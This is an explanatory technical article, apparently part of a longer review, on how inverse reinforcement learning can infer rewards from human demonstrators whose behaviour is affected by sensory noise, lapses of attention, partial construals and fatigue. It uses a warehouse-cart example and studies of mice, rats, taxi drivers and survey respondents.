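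The learned rewards led to policies as good as the expert's in four of five tasks. In the fifth, where a rover decides which rocks to sample, the policy scored 13.4 points below the expert's 21.1. The learned reward for that task made both the expert's policy and a much worse one optimal.

If the learner has only recorded trajectories, Choi and Kim average the features over the expert's belief. An aisle that the worker thinks has a 30% chance of being wet counts as 0.3 wet aisles. With 2,000 trajectories per task, two methods that compare these averages matched the expert's score on four tasks. On the rover task, both scored about 20 with 11 features. With 1,024 features, they scored 17.8 and 19.1, while a third method, which compares the values of policies, fell to −26.4.

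These methods need the expert's beliefs, or the observations to reconstruct them from. In the warehouse, that would mean knowing what the worker saw at every moment. Choi and Kim also assume that the expert acts optimally on those beliefs.

### Noise that grows with the movement

Research on human movement has produced detailed models of sensory and muscular errors, which can be used to infer a person's goals without a record of what they saw. Researchers usually choose a cost function and use these models to predict movements from it. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review of the field, describes optimal control with a user-defined cost function. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, instead infer the cost function from the movements.

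They use a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) model, in which the state changes linearly, costs are quadratic and noise is normally distributed, and add noise that grows with the signal:

x′ = Ax + Bu + fixed noise + noise proportional to u

y = Hx + fixed noise + noise proportional to x

Here x is the state (such as the position and velocity of a hand), u is the command to the muscles, and y is what the person senses. The matrices A, B and H describe the body and the senses. The person minimises the expected sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q sets the penalty for errors such as missing a target, and R sets the penalty for effort.

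Gentle movements are more accurate when noise is proportional to the size of the movement. Suppose the error in each push on the cart has a standard deviation of 10% of the push's length. A single push of one metre then has a standard deviation of 10 cm. Ten pushes of 10 cm each have a standard deviation of 1 cm, and because their errors partly cancel, the standard deviation of the total is only about 3 cm. A learner that assumes the same noise for every push does not account for this gain in accuracy, so it attributes the demonstrator's gentle handling to a dislike of effort.

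### Tracking a belief that nobody recorded

The learner sees the true states but not the person's observations, beliefs or commands. The person acts on a belief that depends on earlier events, so the learner cannot predict the next state from the current one alone. Schultheis and colleagues therefore keep a probability distribution over the belief. Their algorithm runs as follows for each candidate set of costs:

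1. Compute how a person with these costs would best update the belief and choose commands. With proportional noise, each of these rules depends on the other, so the algorithm improves them in turn.
2. Start with a normal distribution over the person's initial belief.
3. From the recorded state and this distribution, predict the next state and the next belief together. The exact prediction isn't normal, because the proportional noise multiplies two random quantities. The algorithm replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.
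4. Find the probability density that this prediction gives to the next recorded state. This is the step's contribution to the likelihood.
5. Use the recorded state to update the distribution over the belief, and return to step 3.

The product of the contributions is the likelihood of the whole movement, and an optimiser searches for the costs that make it largest.

As a simplified example with fixed noise, suppose the cart is 50 cm from the puddle. The learner models the worker's estimate of this distance as having a mean of 50 cm and a standard deviation of 20 cm. The worker wants to be 30 cm away and corrects half of the perceived difference at each step, with a steering error of 5 cm. The predicted next distance is 50 − 0.5 × 20 = 40 cm, with a standard deviation of √(0.5² × 20² + 5²) ≈ 11 cm.

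The logged value is 30 cm, which has a density of 0.024 per centimetre under this prediction. The worker turned in more sharply than expected, so the puddle probably looked farther away than it was. The learner's estimate of what the worker perceived rises from 50 to 66 cm, and its standard deviation falls from 20 to 9 cm.

### Recovering known costs

Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on simulated arm movements with three unknown costs: effort, the hand's final velocity and its final force. With 100 movements, the average error in the logarithm of the costs was 0.027. It rose to 1.766 when the learner left out the proportional noise, and to 0.702 when the learner replaced it with fixed noise of the correct average size. If these are natural logarithms, the typical errors are about 3%, a factor of six and a factor of two. The learner therefore needs to model how the variation in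 a person's movements depends on the size of the movement, as well as how much the movements vary on average.

The errors also grew when the learner received only the hand's position. The error rose from 0.021 to 0.11 for the velocity cost and from 0.031 to 0.26 for the force cost. The simulated positions barely changed, so Schultheis and colleagues suspect that different costs can produce nearly the same movements in this task.

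Schultheis and colleagues also fitted the model to recordings of a rhesus monkey reaching for targets, and the fitted model produced similar movements. This supports the model as a description of reaching but can't confirm the inferred costs, because nobody knows the monkey's true costs. In all these tests, they took the noise levels as given and inferred only the costs.

### Estimating the noise as well

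In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) extend the approach to non-linear movements and estimate the noise together with the costs. They approximate the movement as linear near each recorded state, which lets them compute the likelihood in a single forward pass. Their model can include the random choices of maximum causal entropy IRL as well as errors in the senses and muscles.

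They tested it on four simulated tasks, each with two unknown costs (for effort and final velocity) and two unknown noise levels (for the senses and the movements). For each task they drew 100 sets of these values and simulated 50 trajectories per set. The baseline was a version of maximum causal entropy IRL that doesn't model the demonstrator's imprecise senses. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the true value.

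| Task | Straub and colleagues | Maximum causal entropy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

These figures combine costs and noise levels, so part of the difference arises because the baseline cannot represent sensory noise. The baseline also had to use estimated commands, but its noise estimates remained poor even when it received the true ones. All the trajectories, including those for reaching and walking, came from simulated agents rather than people. The results show that the method can recover the costs and noise levels when the demonstrator behaves roughly as the model assumes.

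### Separating noise from cost

In a fifth task, an agent has to reach a target in a room with one light. The standard deviation of its error in judging its own position is σ times its horizontal distance from the light. With σ at 0.2, the standard deviation is 1 unit at a distance of 5 and 0.2 at a distance of 1. The agent therefore goes towards the light first, away from the target, to find out where it is. An agent that simply likes the light could take a similar route.

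Straub and colleagues simulated 100 trajectories of an agent that had no preference for light. Their method correctly attributed the agent's detour through the bright side of the room to poor visibility, while the baseline inferred that the agent preferred the light. The worker's wide margin is a similar case.

The advantage was less clear in a broader test with 100 combinations of target, visibility and liking for light. The baseline still couldn't estimate the sensory noise, but it estimated the liking for light about as well as the new method did, and it estimated the target's position better. The liking may be hard to estimate. When Straub and colleagues added it to an agent that already sought the light for information, the agent's route hardly changed.

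The worker's average clearance from the puddle can't by itself separate noise from the puddle's penalty, because 33 cm fits a σ of 20 cm with a penalty of 2, a σ of 15 cm with a penalty of about 4, or a σ of 10 cm with a penalty of about 60. If the log includes each trip's clearance, the spread between trips reveals σ. The position tag must be accurate, though, since its errors would add to the spread and make the worker seem less precise and less averse to water.

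Changing the lighting is another test. If brighter light reduces σ from 20 to 10 cm, a worker who minds only wet wheels should reduce the clearance from 33 to 20 cm. A worker who dislikes being near water for its own sake has less reason to move closer. The learner must either know how much the light improves the worker's judgement or measure the spread under both conditions.

Neither test works if workers misjudge their own precision. A worker who believes their σ is 10 cm when it is actually 20 cm will leave only 20 cm. A learner that measures the true spread and assumes the worker knows it will infer a penalty of 0.8 instead of 2.

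Straub and colleagues warn that ambiguous solutions become more likely as the number of unknown values grows. Their method also represents the demonstrator's belief as a single normal distribution, so they expect inaccurate results when a belief has several peaks. For example, a worker who can't tell which of two shiny patches is wet believes the water is in one place or the other, but a single normal distribution could be centred on the dry floor between them.

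## Lapses of attention

When a worker's attention lapses, the aisle they turn into doesn't depend on how much worse one aisle is than the other. This differs from misjudging the distance to a puddle, where the worker is still trying to steer around it.

The Boltzmann model doesn't fit such moments, and the usual remedy is a mixture. With probability 1 − ε the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model, and with probability ε the demonstrator picks one of the k available actions at random:

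P(a | s, R) = (1 − ε) · exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,a′)) + ε / k

*Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar "lapse parameter" as the standard way to model errors that people and animals make even when the evidence is obvious. The mixture also appears in work on learning rewards from people's comparisons. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that people follow the Boltzmann model in 90% of their answers and answer at random in the rest.

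### A limit on what one mistake can do

An action that loses 10 points has a log-probability of about −10 under the Boltzmann model when β is 1. Under the mixture, with ε at 0.05 and four actions, every action has a log-probability of at least ln(0.05/4) = −4.38.

The learner can make a bad mistake more probable by shrinking all the rewards, and this floor limits how much doing so improves the fit. Suppose that each decision has only one serious alternative to the best action, and that the demonstrator usually chooses correctly with 3 points at stake. Under the Boltzmann model, a single 10-point mistake makes halved rewards fit better than the original ones even when there are 32 of these correct decisions. Under the mixture, it does so only when there are at most two.

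The mixture achieves this by reducing the mistake's weight in the fit. Each action's pull on the reward is the same as in the Boltzmann model, multiplied by the probability that the action wasn't a lapse:

weight = (1 − ε) P_B / ((1 − ε) P_B + ε / k)

Here P_B is the action's Boltzmann probability under the current reward. For the worker with β = 2.20 and ε = 0.1, a wrong turn that loses one point has a 36% chance of being a lapse, so it keeps 64% of its weight. A wrong turn that loses three points has a 98% chance of being a lapse, so it has almost no influence.

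But the estimate now depends on ε. From nine long trips and one short one, the learner estimates the long aisle's advantage at 2.20 if it assumes no lapses, 2.83 if it assumes 10%, and 3.50 if it assumes 15%. At 20%, lapses alone account for the trip through the wet aisle, and the estimate has no upper limit.

### Changing the stakes

One worker always chooses correctly when paying attention, but lapses on 20% of trips and then picks an aisle at random. This worker takes the long aisle on 80% + 10% = 90% of trips. A worker who never lapses and follows the Boltzmann model with β = 2.20 also takes it on 90% of trips. Observing more trips through the same two aisles can't distinguish these workers.

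Choices with different stakes can distinguish a lapsing worker from a Boltzmann worker. Suppose the manager offers two dry aisles of 20 and 30 metres, and later two of 20 and 50 metres. The wrong choice adds ten metres in the first layout and thirty in the second, so the learner can infer that the stakes have tripled without knowing what a metre is worth to the worker. The lapsing worker still chooses the longer aisle on 10% of trips, while the Boltzmann worker's error rate drops to 0.14%. Over thirty trips in the second layout, the lapsing worker has a 96% chance of making at least one mistake, compared with 4% for the Boltzmann worker.

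A real worker may both lapse and misjudge small differences. If the worker lapses on 10% of trips and otherwise follows the Boltzmann model, the error rate is 14% when the longer route adds ten metres and 5.1% when it adds thirty. Nearly all the errors at thirty metres are lapses, and half of all lapses produce the right choice by chance, so the learner can estimate ε at about 10% by doubling the 5.1% error rate. Removing the lapses from the ten-metre data leaves an error rate of (0.14 − 0.05)/0.9 = 10%, which gives the correct advantage of 2.20.

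A learner that used only the Boltzmann model would estimate the advantage at 1.82 in the layout with ten extra metres and 2.92 in the layout with thirty. It would infer that thirty extra metres are only 1.6 times as bad as ten.

A faulty position tag also misreads at the same rate whatever is at stake, so the learner needs a second, independent tag to tell lapses from misreadings. Both tags will usually report the wrong aisle after a lapse, but they will usually disagree after a misreading.

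### Whether real lapses ignore the stakes

Animal experiments give some reason to doubt the test's assumption that lapses are equally common at all stakes. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) trained rats to judge whether a series of clicks, flashes or both was fast or slow. The rats lapsed on about 21% of trials with sound alone, 17% with light alone and 6% with both.

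Pisupati and colleagues conclude that the rats lapsed because they were exploring, meaning that they sometimes tried the apparently worse option because they were unsure what reward it would bring. To test whether rats lapse less on combined trials because a combined signal holds their attention better, they added trials in which the rats heard informative clicks but saw flashes at a rate that gave almost no clue to the answer. These trials were as noticeable as the other combined ones, so inattention should have been equally common, but the rats lapsed more often. In another test, changing the reward for one of the two responses changed only the lapses associated with that response.

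*Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* reports that monkeys learned most in the sessions where they lapsed most. Fatigue or disengagement would more likely have produced the opposite pattern. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* uses data from 152 rats to propose another explanation, that the after-effects of earlier trials bias the next decision.

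A worker who knows both aisles well has little reason to explore, so these findings matter more for demonstrators who are new to a task. A new worker might try the wet aisle once to see how slippery it is. The mixture would treat that trip as noise, although it was a sensible way to gather information.

Leaving lapses out of a model can also distort estimates of how well a demonstrator perceives. When Pisupati and colleagues fitted their data without lapses, or with one lapse rate for every kind of trial, the rats seemed to combine sight and sound better than is theoretically possible. When they let the rate vary between kinds of trial, the rats' performance was indistinguishable from the theoretical optimum.

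### A separate reliability for each action

In *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (2014), Zheng, Liu and Ni give each recorded action i its own inverse temperature βᵢ between 0 and 1, which they call its reliability. The lapse mixture is the special case in which βᵢ is either zero (a random action) or some fixed value.

The learner doesn't know the reliabilities, so it needs a prior for them. Zheng and colleagues expect sparse noise, in which most actions are close to optimal and a few are badly wrong. They write βᵢ = exp(−g²), so g = 0 means full reliability and g = 2 means a reliability of 0.018. They choose a Laplace distribution for g, with density proportional to exp(−b|g|), where b is a setting. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and long tails.

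The heavy tails of the Laplace prior make it easier for the learner to dismiss an action completely. With b = 1, the Laplace density at g = 2 is about three times that of a normal distribution with the same height at zero, and at g = 3 it is almost 60 times as high. A normal prior would keep the reliability of a badly wrong action too high, so the action would still distort the learned reward.

The algorithm is a form of EM:

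1. Start with a guess at the reward.
2. In the E-step, use the current reward to estimate the reliability of every action. An action that looks much worse than its alternatives gets a low reliability.
3. In the M-step, estimate the reward again, giving more weight to the reliable actions. Zheng and colleagues use Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk sampler for this and take the average of its samples.
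4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reward stops changing.

The E-step has no exact formula, so Zheng and colleagues estimate it by sampling. To make sampling easier, they rewrite the Laplace distribution as a mixture of normal distributions with different variances. In their experiments, the E-step usually converged in fewer than ten rounds, with fewer than 80 samples on average.

They first tested the method on grids where each square had a random penalty and simulated agents tried to reach an exit with the lowest total penalty. They gave 10% of the paths a reliability of around 0.1 and the others around 0.9. They compared the method, which uses a Laplace prior, with ordinary Bayesian IRL and with a version that used a normal prior. The Laplace version was the most accurate at recovering the rewards and the policy, and the best at identifying the unreliable paths.

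The test provides less evidence about brief lapses than the model might lead readers to expect. Zheng and colleagues gave all the actions on a path the same reliability to make unreliable paths easier to detect, since the learner could then combine evidence from the whole path. If a worker daydreams at one junction and then recovers, the learner has only one action from which to detect the lapse. The simulated agents also followed the choice model that the method assumes, and Zheng and colleagues tuned the prior carefully.

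### Taxis in Shenzhen

Their second test used taxi routes from a part of Shenzhen with about 500 road segments. They selected over 3,000 trajectories and held back 15% for testing. The test trajectories all came from taxis with passengers. About 10% of the training trajectories came from empty taxis or from drivers who human labellers said had made obvious detours.

The Laplace version predicted the test routes best. Its average negative log-likelihood per action was concentrated around 0.04, or a probability of about 96% for a typical turn. It was also the best of the three methods at identifying empty taxis in training sets from four different days. Ziebart and colleagues had discarded about 30% of their Pittsburgh trips before fitting, whereas this method could identify which trips to ignore during fitting.

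Few of the unusual trips were lapses of attention, though. An empty taxi is looking for passengers, so its driver may be choosing well for a different goal. Zheng and colleagues also mention experienced drivers who take detours on purpose to increase the fare. Part of the variation therefore comes from differences between drivers and their purposes rather than from inattention. Zheng and colleagues conclude from the test that sparse noise is common in real driving data, but they set the 10% share themselves.

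The method also needs most actions to be reliable, because it assesses each action using the current reward estimate and updates that estimate from the actions it rates as reliable. If most of the training routes had come from empty taxis, the estimated reward could have reflected what attracts drivers looking for passengers, and the method would then have treated trips with passengers as noise. Even with few unusual routes, performance could deteriorate when Zheng and colleagues made the prior less tolerant of them.

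*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for preferences about risk. The learner can identify the true preference from a limited set of candidates whatever pattern the errors follow, provided that the observed choices are not completely random. The speed of learning is proportional to 2P − 1, where P is the lowest probability of a choice that agrees with the true preference, so the guarantee requires P to be above 0.5. A worker who sometimes lapses but otherwise chooses well meets this condition, because random lapses alone can't lower the probability of choosing the better of two options below 50%.

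### Lapses that come in runs

In the mixture, a lapse on one trip does not change the probability of a lapse on the next. Ashwood and colleagues tested this assumption with data from 37 mice. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to report the side. The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, in which the animal is in one of several unobserved states and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each state has its own rule for turning what the mouse sees into a choice.

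The ordinary lapse model is a special case with two states, in which the chance of a lapse doesn't depend on the previous state. A three-state model predicted the choices of all 37 mice better. In one state, which Ashwood and colleagues call engaged, the mouse relied heavily on the pattern. In the other two, it mostly favoured one side. The typical mouse stayed engaged for 24 trials at a time and in each biased state for 12 or 13. If lapses occurred independently on 20% of trials, they would last 1.25 trials on average.

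One mouse was right on 80% of trials overall, but on 90% when engaged and on about 60% in the biased states. It was quite reliable for long stretches and poor for others, but a single lapse rate would imply that it was slightly unreliable all the time. The average gain in prediction across the mice was a modest 2.8 percentage points over the ordinary lapse model.

Suppose the worker behaves similarly, with engaged spells averaging 24 trips and disengaged spells averaging 12. The worker takes the wet aisle on 5% of trips when engaged and 50% when disengaged. The table gives the probability that the worker was disengaged on the middle trip of three, based only on those three trips.

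| Three trips in a row | Probability of disengagement on the middle trip |
|---|---|
| Long, wet, long | 62% |
| Wet, wet, wet | 99.6% |
| Wet, long, wet | 92% |

If lapses were independent, the probability of a lapse would be 83% for any wet trip and 21% for any long one. The hidden Markov model instead discounts a run of mistakes more heavily than an isolated mistake. It also discounts a correct choice in the middle of a bad spell, which was probably luck. Three wet trips in one distracted spell therefore affect the estimated reward much less than three separate mistakes would.

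Later studies have extended the approach. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* analysed 123 mice and found two engaged and two disengaged states. Past choices, rewards and the side on which the pattern appeared helped predict switches between them. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* used a different model of how each decision unfolds and found similar states in rats. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) models people as alternating between an engaged and a lapsed strategy, and assumes they keep updating their expectations of reward during lapses. In a large clinical trial, *HMM for Discovering Decision-Making Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning Experiments* (2024) found that patterns of engagement differed between people with depression and healthy participants.

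The evidence that people disengage in the way mice do is weaker. Ashwood and colleagues also analysed 27 people who compared the motion of two clouds of dots. A model with two or three lasting states described 24 of them better than the ordinary lapse model did. But in the two states the researchers examined, people were biased towards opposite answers and still paid attention to the dots. A learner that discarded the data from one of these states as inattentive would lose useful data.

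In most of these experiments, the researchers also knew the right answer on every trial, but an IRL learner has to infer the reward and the attentive periods together. Other signs of attention could help. In all 37 mice, response times differed between engaged and disengaged states, and the most extreme times came from the disengaged states. A log of how long the worker pauses at the junction might offer a similar clue.

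*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) adds hidden states to IRL by letting a demonstrator switch between several rewards. Such a model could represent disengagement as a state in which every reward is zero, so all actions are equally likely. The model also keeps a memory of earlier events, because a hidden Markov model can't represent switches that depend on accumulated experience, such as those caused by fatigue.

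### Looking away on purpose

Some inattention is a choice, as when a driver accepts worse steering in order to read a screen. *Exact Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control for Modeling Human Attention Switching* (Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues, 2016) models a driver who tries to stay in lane while using the car's infotainment system. The driver can attend to only one task at a time, and the model penalizes each switch.

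The modelled driver knows the car's exact position while looking at the road. When the driver looks away, the driver still knows only the steering angle exactly, and uncertainty about the position grows until the next glance at the road. Each glance removes all the uncertainty, so the number of time steps since the last one is enough to calculate how much has built up. Schmitt and colleagues can therefore apply maximum causal entropy IRL to the driver's beliefs without further approximation, although problems of this kind are usually too hard to solve exactly. They infer four weights for lane position and steering, one for the value of the screen, and one for the penalty for switching.

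They compared this approach with a regression that predicts the driver's actions directly. In simulations, both methods learned from a bend at 50 km/h and, with 256 training sequences, predicted the car's movements well on that bend. On an opposite bend at 80 km/h, the IRL method's error score rose only from 19.3 to 19.4, while the regression's rose from 19.3 to 718. Two samples from the true policy would score about 19.15.

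The recovered weights were less accurate than the predictions. Even with 1,024 sequences, they differed from the true ones by about 20% on average. The search also had the advantage of starting from the true weights, which would be unknown for real drivers.

Schmitt and colleagues then used 1,452 five-second recordings of real highway driving. The IRL method's median squared error in the car's lateral position was 0.015, compared with 0.096 for the regression. If these are square metres, the typical errors are about 12 and 31 cm. The IRL method did equally well at speeds it hadn't trained on.

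A fixed lapse rate is the wrong model for a person who looks away by choice. A worker who reads a scanner while pushing the cart may look down at it when the floor is clear and look up before a puddle. Mistakes would then be rarer where more is at stake, and the stakes test would wrongly suggest that the worker never lapses.

### Planning with part of the picture

A person can also watch the road throughout and still leave something important out of the plan. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a decision-maker who includes only some of the objects in a scene and then plans perfectly as if the others did not exist. The chosen set of objects, C, is called a construal. Its probability is

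P(C | s) ∝ exp(V(s, π_C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ φᵢ(s, C))

V(s, π_C) is the value of the resulting plan in the real world, and |C| is the number of objects in the construal, each of which requires one point of mental effort. The last term represents habits. For example, if φᵢ counts the patches of ice in the construal, a negative λᵢ means that the person tends to overlook ice.

For the cart, suppose the only object is the wet floor. A worker who includes it in the construal takes the long aisle and scores −3, minus 1 for the effort, which equals the −4 scored by a worker who leaves it out and takes the short aisle. Without any habit, the two construals are therefore equally likely, so the worker overlooks the wet floor half the time. A habit of λ = 2.2 in favour of noticing wet floors gives the nine-to-one ratio in the log. If a wet floor took away 5 points instead of 2, a worker without the habit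 would notice it 95% of the time.

Unlike random lapses, these errors become rarer as the stakes rise and all go in the same direction, because a worker who overlooks the water always takes the shorter aisle.

Attention-aware inverse planning estimates the habits λ from behaviour. It calculates how probable the recorded actions are under each construal, averages over the construals, and searches for the λ values that make those actions most probable. Banerjee and colleagues tested it on a small grid called DrivingWorld, where reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a cone loses 10 and hitting a parked car loses 100. Ice carries no penalty, but it makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time.

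With 125 trajectories from each of 1,000 simulated drivers, the method recovered habits concerning ice and cones well, but it was less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for a crash is so large that even a driver with a habit of ignoring parked cars usually includes them in the plan, so the habit has little effect on behaviour.

### Where ordinary IRL fails

Banerjee and colleagues also gave ordinary IRL 100 trajectories from a simulated driver with a moderate tendency to overlook ice. They supplied the true reward and let the learner add one bonus for driving on ice and another for driving on ice between cones. It could also fit β, ε (the rate of random choices), and the discount factor.

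None of the fitted combinations reproduced the driver's behaviour. The original driver crossed two patches of ice between the cones about equally often. The best-fitting IRL policy crossed the first but largely avoided the second, and it was so noisy that it sometimes failed to reach the goal. A random-choice rate did not solve the problem because the driver's errors came from planning carefully for a road without ice, not from chance.

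Banerjee and colleagues tried only the true reward plus the two bonuses. The earlier solution of the Boltzmann model implies that a reward with a free value for every state and action could match how often the driver took each action in each position. But it couldn't reproduce behaviour that depends on a construal held for the whole drive. Suppose a driver overlooks all ice on half of the drives and crosses two patches, but avoids both on the other half. A policy that depends only on the car's position could cross each patch half the time. But if the car's position before the second patch doesn't depend on whether it crossed the first, the policy would cross exactly one patch on half of all drives, which the driver never does.

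To test the method on a larger problem, Banerjee and colleagues used ten recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They simulated 215 drivers, each of whom paid attention to one other vehicle at a time, with habits that depended on how the vehicles were moving. Eighty trajectories per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving, were enough to estimate these habits reliably. The surrounding traffic followed the recordings, but these drivers were simulated, so the method still needs to be tested on people.

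The method also assumes that the reward is known and that each driver keeps the same construal throughout a drive. In the warehouse, the learner is trying to find out the reward, and a worker who overlooks wet floors takes the same aisle as one who doesn't mind them. A warning sign beside the water could help the learner tell them apart. If the worker starts taking the long aisle once the sign is up, the earlier trips probably reflected inattention. If the worker reads the sign and still takes the short aisle, the learner has better evidence that the worker doesn't much mind wet floors.

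## Fatigue over a session

A worker who notices the wet floor at the start of a shift may overlook it a few hours later. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. According to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Norman Mackworth first studied it systematically during the Second World War, when he saw that radar operators detected fewer targets the longer they watched. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call it one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but after more than 75 years of research, psychologists still disagree about its cause.

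### How performance changes with time on task

The decline typically occurs within the first 20–35 minutes of a task, and half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which people's detection of targets fell by 15% in 30 minutes of monotonous work. In *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering*, reaction times worsened roughly linearly over four blocks of a test, and the block accounted for about 12% of the variation within participants.

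Strength can fade faster than attention. In *Neural mechanisms underlying the effects of physical fatigue on effort-based choice* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2020), 20 people repeatedly squeezed a grip sensor. After about 15 squeezes, they were failing three quarters of their attempts to reach the required force.

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) reports how long robot operators worked before they reported discomfort, in nine sessions per device. The averages were 62 minutes with a flat screen, 63 with a 3D screen and 19 with a virtual-reality headset. The team left out two short sessions each for the 3D screen and the headset. Including them lowers those averages to 54 and 16 minutes. The times measure discomfort, so they give only a rough idea of when the demonstrations get worse.

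If tired operators take detours, a robot that imitates them probably will too. In Maniformer's experiments, robots trained on demonstrations with detours kept about 90% of the extra path length. But operators also improve with practice. Six operators went from 180–400 successful items per hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks, so a tired operator in the sixth week may still do better than a rested one in the first.

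Guiding a robot arm by hand is more physical than controlling it remotely. In the user study in *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), most participants would choose remote control for large-scale data collection.

### When late choices look less important

If tiredness affected all kinds of choice alike, a learner with a single β would mainly get the scale of the rewards wrong. But work often comes in a fixed order, so tiredness can affect some kinds of choice more than others. Suppose the worker starts every shift with a choice between two dry aisles of 20 and 30 metres, and ends it with the usual choice between 30 dry metres and 20 wet ones. The better option is worth 1 point more in both cases. The worker chooses correctly on 95% of trips early in the shift, when β is 3, but on only 73% late in the shift, when β is 1.

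The log-odds of these percentages are 3 and 1. A learner that assumes the same β all day therefore infers that the late choice matters a third as much as the early one. It sets 10d = 3 and r − 10d = 1, so d = 0.3 and r = 4. With these weights, one wet aisle is as bad as 13 metres of walking, but for this worker it is as bad as 20. A robot using them would go through the water to save 15 metres, which the worker wouldn't do. If the shift ran in the opposite order, the learner would infer 40 metres instead of 13. More shifts in the same order would make it more certain of the wrong answer.

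In gridworld tests with Bayesian IRL, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found it better to underestimate the demonstrator's β slightly than to overestimate it. But a lower β doesn't help here, because any fixed value leaves the early choice three times as important as the late one.

A similar distortion appears in real data. Bradley and Daly (1992), in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, analysed how about 300 Stockholm bus commuters ranked nine possible services. They treated each ranking as a series of choices (the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on) and estimated a scale factor for each choice, which plays the role of β. By the eighth choice it had fallen to 0.24 of its initial value. Having to change buses came out 0.59 times as bad as a 20% fare increase when they assumed one scale throughout, and 1.07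 times as bad when they used separate scales. The fall in scale may not be due to fatigue, since the commuters may have cared little about the order of the worst options, but it distorts the estimates in the same way whatever its cause. Differences in scale also didn't explain all the changes between ranks, so the second figure may also be wrong.

Fatigue can also push errors in one direction. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reviews evidence that people who miss more signals over time may still see them as well as before but need to be surer before they respond. For example, a rested onion sorter might discard 84% of blemished onions and 16% of good ones. If fatigue makes the sorter worse at seeing blemishes, those figures might change to 69% and 16%. If it makes the sorter more reluctant to discard anything, they might change to 69% and 7%. In the second case, a lower β would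 wrongly describe the sorter as choosing more randomly.

### Letting β change

The simplest remedy is a β that depends on time, such as βₜ = β₀ exp(−λt), where λ is the rate of decline. A random walk is more flexible:

ln βₜ = ln βₜ₋₁ + a small random change

The logarithm keeps β positive. The walk can go up as well as down, so it allows for a slow start or a recovery after lunch. The learner estimates the βₜ values along with the reward.

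Survey researchers have used this idea for decades. In a second study, Bradley and Daly analysed 234 Dutch travellers' choices between pairs of train services that differed in fare, time, transfers and comfort. The scale was 0.63 of its second-choice value at the tenth choice and 0.24 of it from the fifteenth onwards. The decline at the end may be exaggerated, because the survey ended once the software could infer a person's full ranking. The people who reached a fifteenth question may therefore have been less consistent from the start.

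Each traveller saw the pairs in a different random order. The estimated value of an hour's travel time was almost the same whether the scale could vary (11.56 guilders) or not (11.60 guilders). Bradley and Daly recommend random order and no more than about ten choices.

Later surveys give less reason to worry about fatigue in the first few minutes. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, examined five surveys with 8 to 16 choices per person, all in random order, and found that scale did not generally decline and rose in some samples. In the Danish survey, non-commuters' first answers depended heavily on which option was on the left. These results count against a model in which β can only fall, but they don't rule out fatigue in the third hour of a shift, since answering sixteen questions takes far less time.

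Random order removes most of the distortion in the cart example. If half the trips of each kind come early and half late, the worker chooses correctly on 84% of both, and the learner estimates both advantages at 1.67. The ratio is right, but only because the true advantages are equal. The learner would estimate an advantage of 3 points at 3.72, which is 2.2 times its estimate for an advantage of 1 point, instead of 3 times. It still needs a changing β to get that ratio right, and a warehouse can't always shuffle its deliveries.

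If β can change over a session, a learner that sees different choices early and late can't tell whether the worker has become less reliable (a lower β) or the late choice matters less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the general point that estimating β requires a calibration reward, a choice whose value the learner already knows.

Repeating one reference choice whose value stays the same is enough to correct for fatigue here. For example, the worker could choose between the dry aisles of 20 and 30 metres every half hour. If the log-odds of a correct choice fall from 3 early in the shift to 1 late in the shift, the learner multiplies its late estimates by three. However, the method needs many extra trips, which tire the worker further. Even with 50 reference trips early in the shift and 50 late, the 95% range for that multiplier is about 1.4 to 6.4.

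The robot could also ask a tired worker for an easier kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), the learner estimates a separate β for each type of feedback and can ask for comparisons when demonstrations are unreliable. Late in a shift, the robot could show the worker two recorded trips and ask which was better.

### When effort costs more

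The reference choice above assumes that the worker minds walking ten metres equally all day. A tired worker may mind it more, in which case the worker's preferences have changed and the trips through the water late in the day are not mistakes.

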